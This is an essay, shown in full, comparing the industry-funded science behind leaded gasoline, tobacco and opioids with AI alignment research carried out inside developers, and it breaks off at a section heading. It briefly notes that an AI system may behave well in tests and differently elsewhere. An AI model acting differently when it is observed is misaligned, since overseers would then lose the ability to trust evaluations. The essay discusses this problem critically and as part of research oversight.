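# Industry-built scientific reassurance: leaded gasoline, tobacco, prescription opioids and the comparison with AI alignment

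## What it means for an industry to build scientific reassurance

Leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids each did harm on a very large scale, and the makers of each could point to scientists who judged the product acceptably safe. The makers funded many of those scientists. Historians, public-health researchers and philosophers of science have since learned much about how such reassurance is produced, using company papers released through lawsuits, measurements by outsiders, statistical comparisons and computer models. Their findings now bear on research into whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do what people intend, because much of that research takes place inside the companies that build AI. In all four cases, the question is how much weight to give the agreement of scientists who depend on the maker of the product they study.

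Expert agreement is evidence to the extent that the experts would have disagreed if the facts were different. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of researchers would approve a safe product nine times in ten and a harmful one three times in ten. Their approval then triples the odds that the product is safe. If they would approve the harmful product eight times in ten, because they need the maker's money or see only the maker's data, and the rate for safe products stays the same, their approval multiplies the odds by only 1.125, even if none of them lies. Fifty researchers who all rely on one laboratory's data provide evidence closer to that of one independent researcher than that of fifty. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the field works, which readers of its published conclusions usually cannot see.

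### Three products

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted a fuel additive that would stop "knock", the premature ignition of gasoline, in its new high-performance engine. Its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, GM, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to produce the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature. Workers who made the additive soon went mad and died. The companies maintained that the public, which was exposed to the lead only through exhaust, was not at risk. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, and the companies' claim prevailed until the mid-1960s. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting some 200,000 tons of lead a year.

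The cigarette companies had a harder case to make, because outside scientists had already published experiments linking tobacco to cancer. Philip Morris, Lorillard, American Tobacco and others responded jointly with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (Jan. 4, 1954), an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said that there was "no proof" that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that they were setting up a research committee. In public, the companies kept saying the link was "not proven" until the end of the 1990s. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 1998 legal settlement ordered the dissolution of three of the industry's research bodies.

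Opioids are painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. The disputed claims were about prescribing them long-term for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone tablet, in January 1996 and marketed it aggressively for this use, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*. Its central assurance was that patients prescribed opioids for pain rarely became addicted. According to ProMarket, Purdue's 1997 promotional material put the figure at "less than 1 percent". Other manufacturers, distributors, pharmacy chains and management consultants also stood to gain from this message. It prevailed from the mid-1990s until about 2010, and prescription opioid use in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2011.

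### Consensus, doubt and amplification

A *reassuring consensus* is broad expert agreement, or the appearance of it, that a product is safe enough to keep using. Leaded gasoline had one. Most of what anyone knew about the additive's effects came from a single industry-funded laboratory directed by the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM funded and conducted every study of the additive for 40 years. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* points out that the industry also relied on the scientists it supported to communicate and interpret the research. Health officials had almost nowhere to get a second opinion. The government was enforcing the maker's claim by 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop disparaging Ethyl's gasoline on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" to the public.

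Scientists never agreed about the additive's safety as much as they appeared to. At a conference on the additive in May 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale, David Edsall of Harvard and Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, warned that it endangered the public. Nobody refuted them. The committee that let sales resume also urged long-term, publicly funded research, but the Public Health Service never carried it out. For the next 35 years, lead received almost no attention as a public-health issue. Because part of the consensus was only an absence of discussion, the definition has to include the appearance of agreement.

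Tobacco followed another pattern, *manufactured doubt*, in which an industry tries to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product" and recommends doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public mind. A company with a scientific consensus behind it would not have needed this plan. (The evidence was more settled in 1969 than in 1954, when some executives may well have thought the charge would not hold up.) The 1954 advertisement did make a positive claim of safety, but scientists in general never endorsed it, and the strategy did not require them to. A few credible dissenters are enough to keep a question open, whereas settling it in the product's favour requires most of a field to agree. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg,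 2021) compares such tactics across five industries and organisations, and describes these groups as misrepresenting "knowable facts".

The opioid industry repeated weak evidence until it was treated as established fact. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of documents disclosed in litigation for 15 scientific articles, including a one-paragraph 1980 letter on addiction in hospital patients. They found the articles used in 3,666 documents to support five inaccurate claims. One claim was that a patient who seems addicted may have "pseudoaddiction" and need a larger dose, a concept that came from a case report on a single patient. The articles were cited in sales training, then in courses for doctors, and then in professional guidelines and by charities with no product to sell.

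Opioids came closer to a reassuring consensus than tobacco ever did. In 1996 two professional bodies, the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine, jointly endorsed opioids for chronic non-cancer pain, a step which *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* places at the start of the rise in prescribing. Pain specialists agreed, but the wider profession took persuading. Ten of the 15 articles that Gupta and colleagues traced had appeared in pain journals, many of them by overlapping sets of authors. Purdue also sent its sales force template letters for answering doctors who worried about addiction, which it would hardly have done if doctors had already been convinced. Nor did the industry have a monopoly on the evidence. Any researcher with access to patients could in principle have counted how many became addicted, whereas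 for decades almost nobody outside the lead industry had the funds to study its additive.

Gupta and colleagues note that writers on the subject use "manufacturing of doubt" for the promotion of weak evidence as well as for attacks on strong evidence. Distinguishing these from each other, and from a reassuring consensus, is useful because each calls for a different response. Where a company has manufactured doubt about strong evidence, outsiders already have the answer, and the difficulty is getting people to act on it. A doctor who suspected that a claim about opioids rested on weak evidence could have looked up the original article. Neither remedy is available against a reassuring consensus, because the contrary evidence does not exist until somebody outside the industry gathers it.

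### Fraud, sponsorship bias and honest error

All three industries gave scientists a conflict of interest. The National Academies defined this in 2009 as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* lists the integrity of research and the welfare of patients among the primary interests. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Because the definition concerns circumstances, a scientist can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, and the conflict alone does not prove wrongdoing.

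Fraud also requires someone to knowingly state a falsehood or hide a fact that readers need. In 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* printed an unsigned editorial reporting the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline as far as public health was concerned. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health wrote it. Rosner (2026), one of the two historians who uncovered the affair, relates that Hayhurst secretly consulted for the manufacturers, kept them informed as he wrote, and sat on the journal's editorial committee. (Rosner declares his own interest as a witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and asbestos.) Readers had a right to know who was paying Hayhurst, but it is harder to say whether he believed what he wrote. Needleman and Gee quote a private letter from the same year in which he agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public, but added that human progress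 could not go on under such restrictions.

Courts have treated some industry reassurance as a crime. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* records that in 2007 a Purdue company paid $470 million in fines to federal and state agencies for misbranding OxyContin as non-addictive, and that three executives pleaded guilty. The executives' offences were misdemeanours.

*Sponsorship bias* is the tendency of research paid for by a firm to reach conclusions that suit the firm, and it can arise without anyone making a false statement. A company can choose the question, the comparison group and the length of the study, and can leave unwelcome results unpublished. It can also fund honest researchers whose methods already favour it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that many of these techniques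 break no scientific norm, which is part of their appeal to a company that wants to avoid censure.

Reassurance can also come from plain error. In *The Polluters*, a review of Ross and Amter's history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) finds the scientists and engineers who enabled the polluters the most interesting figures in the book. They were intelligent, often well-meaning, and thought they knew best how to manage pollution. An error may also begin with the people who use a result. In WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Hershel Jick, who co-wrote the letter, speaks of his "angst" over what became of it.

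A scientific consensus can be worthless even if nobody lied, though critics of an industry tend to look for liars and have found some in the tobacco and opioid archives. The value of experts' approval depends on how likely they are to approve a harmful product, and fraud, bias and error all raise that chance. They call for different responses, because disclosing who paid a scientist lets readers discount that scientist's opinion but doesn't help against a mistake that paid and unpaid scientists share.

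### Alignment and the companies that study it

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to research on how to do this and how to check that it has worked. Checking is itself difficult, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. A *developer* here is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Alignment research is largely a *developer-embedded field*, meaning that many of its members work for developers and many of the rest depend on them for models, data or money.

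There is no consensus that AI alignment is solved. But suppose a developer one day announces that it is, and most specialists agree. A legislator deciding whether to believe this would turn to the people who understand the systems best, and a large share of them would depend on a developer for their salary, grants or access. This would resemble the history of lead more than that of tobacco, because the developer would be making a positive claim that its product is safe enough to use, and there might be no large body of independent findings to weigh against it.

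Bak-Coleman and colleagues give reasons to take the worry seriously for technology companies in general. The industry that regulators might restrain also generates and controls the data they would need. Its scientists typically work under non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies held data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal grounds for keeping it private. However, their paper is a perspective article that argues a position, and most of its cases come from social media, above all from Meta. It discusses AI developers mainly as companies that promote the benefits of their products, and in the case of Timnit Gebru. By the paper's account, Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Separate evidence is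 needed to establish how far the pattern extends to alignment research.

Working closely with a product also has benefits. Companies are often the first to notice a harm, because they have the expertise and see the product in use, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues expressly reject a complete separation of industry from academic research. An alignment researcher inside a developer may know things about a model that no outsider can find out. A claim of success might also be true. Lead was known to be poisonous centuries before anyone put it in fuel, whereas the dangers that concern alignment researchers come largely from systems that do not exist yet. Experts who depend on the maker are therefore better informed but less free to report bad news. Which effect is stronger in a given field is an empirical question.

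### What each kind of evidence can show

Internal documents are the best guide to intent because they can show what a company knew, when it knew it and what it hoped a research programme would achieve. They usually become public only after litigation, and even then incompletely. The archive that Gupta and colleagues searched, for example, did not yet hold the papers from Purdue's own settlement. Their method also could not measure how much the citations had changed what doctors prescribed.

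A company's intent does not settle whether its product is dangerous, since even a cynical company can sell something harmless. Finding out requires an *outside test*, a measurement made with money, methods and access that the maker does not control. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who began studying lead through his work on the age of the Earth, made the measurements that discredited the industry's account of lead.

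To make a statistical comparison, researchers collect many studies of similar products, sort them by who paid, and check whether the sponsored ones more often favour the sponsor. This can establish a tendency across a literature, but it cannot show that any particular study is biased. The tendency may also arise simply because sponsors choose to test different things from independent scientists.

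Simulation models are the most abstract of the four. Modellers program a community of imaginary researchers who run experiments, share results and update their beliefs, then add a company that funds some of them or publicises some of their findings. If the community comes to believe something false even though every researcher is honest, the modellers have found a mechanism that could produce a false consensus. Finding out whether that mechanism operated in a real industry requires historical evidence.

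## Leaded gasoline: how one company-funded laboratory came to define what was safe

The US government could have studied leaded gasoline before it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them replied that they might take a year and advised the Service to get its data from industry, according to the historians Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?* The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked DuPont about the danger. Thomas Midgley answered that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

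Under an agreement of September 1923, GM funded animal experiments at the US Bureau of Mines, which supplied the facilities and the government's name. The Public Health Service had no money for the work. GM asked the Bureau not to give the press progress reports, and Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters, in case one leaked. In June 1924 GM gained the right to see manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation asked to add the word "approval", and the Bureau agreed, which let the company veto publication of a government study of its own product. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gas during the war, had turned down GM's offer to do similar research. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), he told the company that he would want more freedom than its "subordinate relations" allowed.

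### Deaths in the plants and a conference in Washington

Between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, seven workers died at the GM plant in Dayton, Ohio, and the DuPont plant in southern New Jersey, and nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. In the last week of October 1924, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 people who worked in one part of Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and left 35 more with tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. DuPont engineers had visited Bayway in September and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", but a supervisor there told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Estimates of total deaths at the three sites range from 11 to 19.

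New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. On October 31, the day after the last Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard objected that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and not let lead dust accumulate. In a letter that winter, Henderson (1925) called it "imperative" to appoint an investigating commission as soon as possible. Cumming eventually called a conference in Washington for May 20, 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales two weeks before it met.

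The plant workers had died from concentrated tetraethyl lead, whereas the public would breathe small amounts of ordinary lead dust for decades. The companies promised to make the plants safe, and many of their critics believed they could. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) argues that the industry badly needed to treat the two hazards separately, because it could solve the first with better working practices, while the second might lead to a ban.

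The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record Henderson's estimate of how much lead a city dweller would inhale. He based it on carbon monoxide, which he and a colleague had already measured in New York traffic at about one part in 10,000 of air. He calculated that an engine running on leaded fuel gives off about 1.4 milligrams of lead with every litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours would inhale 0.4 to 0.5 litres of carbon monoxide and therefore about half a milligram of lead. He acknowledged that this figure would be lower if some of the lead stuck in the muffler. Henderson cited an estimate that taking in one milligram every day would almost certainly cause poisoning. He expected the harm to develop so slowly that nearly every car would run on leaded fuel "before the public and the government awaken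 to the situation".

Hamilton thought the problem was too large to manage. A factory can control its workers' exposure, she told the conference, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find another additive, and gave a British precedent. In 1916 a varnish used on fighter planes was poisoning the workers who applied it. Chemists there found a substitute in the middle of the war, after some 92 cases and 12 deaths.

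Most public-health officials did not share her view or Henderson's, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, favoured further study but saw nothing in the statistics from large cities to justify stopping sales. Many people also believed oil was running out, which made a more efficient fuel look valuable.

### The Kehoe paradigm

Kehoe was 31 and had qualified as a doctor five years earlier. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, had hired him in May 1924 to investigate the poisonings at the plants. At the conference he sounded less like a salesman than Frank Howard, who represented Ethyl and called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Kehoe said that in his opinion industrial progress was "not synonymous with human progress at all". He asked his critics for facts. If anyone could show that the fuel put the public in actual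 danger, he said, its distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a useful material because of opinions.

This rule, that leaded gasoline stays on sale until someone shows actual harm to the public, is called the *Kehoe paradigm*. Lead accumulates in the body over years, so proof of harm could come only after years of exposure, while the companies kept selling the fuel. Kehoe may well have meant the rule as a commitment to evidence. Nriagu draws on the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that Ethyl benefited either way, since it would have been right to sell the fuel if it proved harmless, and the public would have borne the risk if it didn't. No law obliged the company to keep Kehoe's promise.

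The rule also favoured whoever produced the facts. Howard told the conference that most of the facts presented supported the additive, though he granted he was perhaps "a little biased". He was probably right that most did, because most of the data had come from the companies or from the Bureau of Mines study they had paid for.

Two speakers proposed the opposite rule. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all American gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year over the country, and he wanted proof that this was not poisonous before sales resumed. M. DeM. Touart, who had treated men from Bayway, said much the same. Their rule has a weakness, which the industry's defenders were still pointing out in the 1970s. Nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe, and Aub and Touart did not say how much evidence would be enough. A committee of experts soon recommended a middle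 course, which was to allow sales while an independent body kept measuring the effects on people.

### Seven months and 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven recognised experts to investigate, pay for the work entirely from public funds, and have them report by January 1 if possible. The members came from leading universities and had no obvious reason to favour Ethyl. One of them, David Edsall, had told the conference that only prolonged study of a very large number of people could show how serious the hazard was.

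The committee had time for much less than that. Its investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, divided into five groups. Two groups used leaded gasoline: 77 chauffeurs, some of whom had driven on it for about two years, and 57 garage and filling-station workers. Two more groups, 36 chauffeurs and 21 garage workers, used unleaded fuel. The fifth group was 61 men from two factories with heavy lead dust, who showed what serious exposure looked like. This was a careful design by the standards of 1925. The examiners found some stippling (dark specks in red blood cells, which lead can cause) but none of the obvious outward signs of lead poisoning.

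A study of this size could easily miss a serious hazard. Suppose leaded gasoline poisoned one man in a hundred within two years. A sample of 134 users would have about a one-in-four chance of containing no cases (0.99^134 ≈ 0.26). The study also included only working men, not children, and could not detect harm that took ten years to develop.

To judge the risk to everyone else, the committee needed to know how much lead would reach the air. Reid Hunt of Harvard made what he called a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre. Kovarik traces this estimate to a test at Ethyl's laboratory, from which the company concluded that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Henderson's calculation implies about 110 micrograms, more than 5,000 times as much. Both estimates were far off, and Hunt's left the committee with a figure that was much too low. *A Personal Perspective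 on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that by the early 1970s, with many more cars on the road, levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities. That is a hundred times Hunt's figure and about a fiftieth of Henderson's.

The committee reported on January 17, 1926. It found "no good grounds" for a ban "at present", provided that proper regulations governed the fuel's distribution and use. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) acknowledged that they had studied few men over a short time, and that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us". They warned that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause recognisable poisoning in susceptible people, or less obvious chronic disease. They therefore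 insisted that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and asked that Congress fund its continuation under the Surgeon General.

Edsall signed this report without contradicting what he had told the conference. The committee never said that the fuel was safe. But an editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* called the result a "clean bill thus far", and once sales resumed in June 1926, the companies had little reason to emphasize that the finding was provisional.

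No public money followed. Kehoe explained why in a 1928 report that Rosner and Markowitz quote. Because the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, he wrote, the necessary studies should not be repeated at public expense for the time being, but should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", with the Public Health Service supervising. This reversed the reasoning of Howell and his colleagues on the committee, who had asked for public research precisely because a finding of no immediate danger was such weak evidence about the long run. In the same report, Kehoe announced that his own study had found no evidence of a hazard.

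### The Kettering Laboratory

The industry built and equipped a laboratory, named after Kettering, for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati and paid for most of its research. Kehoe directed the laboratory while also serving as the university's professor of industrial medicine and Ethyl's medical director. Nriagu records that the university paid him one dollar a year and the industry paid the rest of his salary.

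The arrangement helped Kehoe's research by letting him examine workers whom no outsider could reach and run experiments for years without applying for new grants. It also meant that the same man produced the evidence, advised the company on it and explained it to the profession. Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak noted in *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards* that the laboratory had reported on its studies to the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1925, 1927 and 1928.

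Kehoe became president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association and of the American Academy of Occupational Medicine, and vice-chairman of the American Medical Association's council on industrial health. A health official who asked these bodies for an independent opinion on lead might therefore have received Kehoe's. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe called his laboratory "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead and said its conclusions had wide influence at home and abroad.

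### How the laboratory arrived at a safe level

Kovarik reduces Kehoe's science to four claims, each backed by measurements: people absorb lead naturally, the body has ways of coping with it, lead below a certain level does no harm, and the public's exposure is far below that level.

The claim that lead is natural grew out of a comparison that surprised Kehoe. For the 1925 conference he needed men who could not have been exposed to leaded gasoline, so he went to Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold it. An employment agency sent him men as they came in. His team asked about their past jobs to rule out work with lead, and the laboratory analysed their urine and faeces without seeing their histories. It found as much lead in these men as in men who worked with the fuel, though Kehoe had results for only ten men in each group at the time.

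Kehoe's critics refused to believe it. Aub said that normal people had no lead in their excreta and that older methods had mistaken manganese for lead. Edsall suspected a technical error and wanted to set the work aside. Howard Haggard of Yale thought the lead must have come from leaded gasoline, although Kehoe had just explained that Columbus had none. Kehoe was probably closer to the truth on this point, because later and far cleaner measurements confirmed that ordinary Americans did carry lead.

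Kehoe's explanation was wrong. Lead was also in paint, food and water, and in the smoke of factories and coal fires, so a man who avoided leaded gasoline could still have lead from industry in his body. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), Needleman, a lead researcher who opposed the industry in the later disputes, describes two more comparison groups with the same flaw. The first was workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same place as men who did. When critics objected, Kehoe tested a second group in a farming village outside Mexico City, far from cars and factories. He found lead in the villagers and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. He also found lead in the dishes they ate from, but dismissed its importance.

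Kehoe's trip to Mexico was a reasonable response to the objection, and he would not have needed to make it if he had wanted to hide something. But every group he chose had its own source of lead, and lead in his laboratory's air and chemicals raised all the readings. Each new group therefore seemed to confirm the earlier results. Patterson, using cleaner methods, later distinguished typical lead levels from natural ones.

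Kehoe used *balance studies* to support the second claim, that the body copes with lead. Volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months, and in some cases years, while the laboratory tracked how much they excreted. In most cases excretion eventually matched intake, and Kehoe inferred that the body reaches an equilibrium.

A person can be in equilibrium, excreting as much lead as they take in, and still carry a dangerous amount in their bones. In the simplest model, the body excretes a fixed fraction *k* of its stored lead *S* each day. With a daily intake *I*, the store changes by *I* − *kS* a day and settles where *S* = *I*/*k*, so someone who takes in twice as much lead ends up carrying twice as much.

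Small measurement errors also matter because stored lead accumulates. Kehoe put the average intake from food and drink at about a third of a milligram a day. If the body kept 3 per cent of that, a difference easily missed when analysing food and faeces, it would store some 10 micrograms a day, or nearly 150 milligrams over 40 years. At the 1925 conference, Aub had already said that practically all the lead stored in the body was in the bones, and Edsall had warned that a change of diet could bring on symptoms in people who had been carrying lead without any.

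The idea of a balance between lead intake and output may be older than the studies. Kovarik quotes Howard's recollection that Midgley had pointed out from the start that everyone took in lead, even from the city water in Dayton, and that what mattered was intake against output. This suggests that Kehoe's employers already had a theory under which his results would be reassuring, though it does not show that he bent his results to fit.

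The third claim required a *threshold*, a level of exposure below which harm is assumed to be absent or acceptable. Kehoe looked for the lowest blood lead level at which a doctor could detect poisoning, and settled on 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. In 1966 he told a US Senate subcommittee that no one had found poisoning below this level, even in infants and very young children. Kovarik gives Kehoe's threshold for children as 60 micrograms. For air, Kehoe used experiments in sealed chambers to estimate a safe lead concentration of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly the level that had alarmed Henderson.

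The blood threshold may have been about right as a measure of when men become visibly ill. It misled because Kehoe defined poisoning by its recognisable symptoms, looked for the lowest level at which those symptoms appeared, and concluded that lower levels did no harm. His data could not show any other kind of harm. Edsall had described such harm in 1925, when he said that for every worker with colic or paralysis, many more would show vague ill health that was easily overlooked. The threshold also became harder to disprove because doctors used it to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. A tired, irritable child with 50 micrograms did not count as a case, and so could not be evidence that this level was too high.

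Kehoe based the fourth claim, that the public was far below the danger level, partly on the finding that people breathed in only about a twentieth as much lead as they ate and drank, which made gasoline look like a minor contributor. This comparison left out the lead that settled out of the air. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first federal rule on lead in gasoline, came to regard roadside dirt and dust, which children swallow, as an important route of exposure. Kehoe also told the Senate that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war despite the growth in traffic, and he attributed the decline to cleaner coal. According to Needleman, a larger share of the early samples came from industrial sites, which could have been enough to produce the decline.

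Bridbord and Hanson note that until the phase-out of leaded gasoline began, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. With so few children below that level, nobody could have identified its effects by comparing them with children above it.

### Approval before publication, and a panel of experts

Ethyl's veto over the Bureau of Mines was not an isolated case. Bridbord and Hanson list prior approval of publications among the ways the industry impeded the flow of information about lead in gasoline. Even without a veto, the company often learned results first. An inventory filed with the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) lists experiments on the distribution of ethyl gasoline that Kehoe and the chemist Graham Edgar presented to Ethyl's board in November 1925, while Howell's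 committee was still at work. Until the early 1970s, the great majority of published studies favoured the industry. Readers of those journals could not tell how much of this was due to the facts about lead and how much to some researchers having needed permission to publish.

In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted an independent review of the health effects of airborne lead, so it paid the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to do one. Academy staff chose the panel by asking people they knew for names. Needleman reports that they passed over four scientists who had long experience with lead and tended to worry about it. One was Patterson. A staff member told *Science* that two of the others, John Goldsmith and Harry Schroeder, might have disrupted the committee's work. The fourth, T. J. Chow, served as a consultant.

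The other consultants included Kehoe and a colleague from the Kettering Laboratory, three men from DuPont and one from Ethyl. Gordon Stopps of DuPont, who had argued for years that tetraethyl lead was harmless, got the job of drafting the sections on adult epidemiology and lead additives. Chow complained about asking company employees to write about their companies' products. The Academy replied that it picked people for their competence, wherever they worked, and that they served as individuals. This principle was defensible, but after 45 years of industry funding, the industry's scientists had done most of the work, so selecting for competence led almost inevitably to them. It does not explain why the Academy left out Patterson, Goldsmith and Schroeder, who were also competent.

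The panel reported in 1972 that it had no conclusive data showing that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised blood lead levels. The industry publicised this as proof of safety. The EPA, concerned about the panel's ties to the oil and additive companies, did not base its own assessment on the report.

By this time the reassurance no longer depended on people paid by the industry. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, wrote to a senator that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Many public-health scientists agreed with him. Some feared that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention from lead paint, which was visibly poisoning children in run-down housing. Their reasons were honest, and the evidence of harm at low levels was thin, partly because hardly anyone outside the industry had funded research into it.

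### Deliberate control, or the science of the time?

Historians and journalists disagree about how much of this the companies planned. According to an investigation in The Nation, the harshest account, the companies controlled the research they paid for and had known of the danger from the start. Rosner and Markowitz are also severe on the companies, but they describe the evidence of the 1920s as ambiguous, since no one could yet explain why lead made some people ill and not others. They put much of the blame on public-health scientists who considered themselves objective and agreed to answer a long-term question with a short study because the economy had come to depend on the car.

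The science had real limits. Aub's group had needed several months to learn how to recover all the lead from a piece of bone, and according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, no blood tests for lead were available when the investigators examined the garage workers in 1925. But *Tetraethyllead* is wrong that nobody understood the widespread stippling as a warning sign. Kehoe had told the conference that May that signs such as stippling were "very good evidence of chronic lead poisoning". The committee saw the stippling and reported the storage of lead as a reason for further study.

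The best evidence of deliberate deception concerns the alternatives to lead. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material that could reduce knock. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene also reduced it. Kovarik has found a letter, written months after the conference, in which Howard described benzene blends as equal or superior to Ethyl's gasoline. Midgley's claim mattered because officials were more willing to accept some risk if they believed the only alternative to lead was a less efficient car.

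Nothing comparable has come to light about Kehoe's measurements, and he seems to have believed them. In 1965 a journal asked him to review a paper in which Patterson attacked his whole position. Kehoe called Patterson woefully ignorant but recommended publication, confident that the argument would fail under public scrutiny.

The companies could benefit from Kehoe without corrupting him, as long as they kept funding his laboratory and the government did not fund another. The scientific standards of the time largely explain the decision of January 1926. They explain much less about the following 40 years, because the committee had already said what study was still needed, who should run it and who should pay for it.

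## Tobacco: research programmes built to keep a question open

Kehoe's laboratory did almost all the research on leaded gasoline for decades. The cigarette companies started from a much weaker position, because independent scientists had published strong evidence against smoking before the industry had a joint research programme.

### The evidence by 1953

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, working with Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, reported on patients in London hospitals. For each patient with lung cancer, their interviewers questioned another of the same sex and similar age who had a different disease. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two were non-smokers. Of the 649 men in the comparison group, 27 were. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 in one group and 622 to 27 in the other, or about 14 times higher among the men with cancer. (With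 only two non-smokers, the true ratio could easily have been half that or double.)

The interviewers usually knew which patients had cancer and might have questioned them harder about smoking. But some patients they interviewed as lung-cancer cases turned out to have something else, and these had smoked about as much as the comparison group. If the interviewers' expectations had produced the result, the misdiagnosed patients should have looked like heavy smokers too.

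In the same year Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a surgeon, published an American study of 605 men with lung cancer. They found that 96.5 per cent had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients without cancer. By late 1953 at least five epidemiological studies were in print. That November a statistical panel at Britain's Ministry of Health concluded in an unpublished report that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real and probably causal.

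The companies could still object that a statistical association does not prove cause. In December 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger weakened that objection with an experiment. They collected tar from machine-smoked cigarettes, dissolved it in acetone and painted it repeatedly on the shaved backs of mice. Skin cancer developed in 44 per cent of these mice and in none of the mice painted with acetone alone.

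Findings from mouse skin do not necessarily apply to human lungs, and many scientists wanted more evidence. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the racketeering case against the tobacco companies, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. It was therefore reasonable for a company to call for more research in 1953.

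### An agreement among rivals

That December, the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a joint response. The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief summarising the findings in Kessler's case, recounts that they agreed not to compete by suggesting that one company's cigarettes were less risky than another's. Competition might otherwise have led one of them to advertise what was wrong with the rest. (The companies later promoted "light" brands as less harmful anyway.)

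Their adviser was John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. So in the Frank Statement, published in January 1954, they promised money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

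Kessler found that the companies had by then documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. They could perhaps still say in good faith that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, but it is much harder to see how they could say they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

### Real scientists on the board

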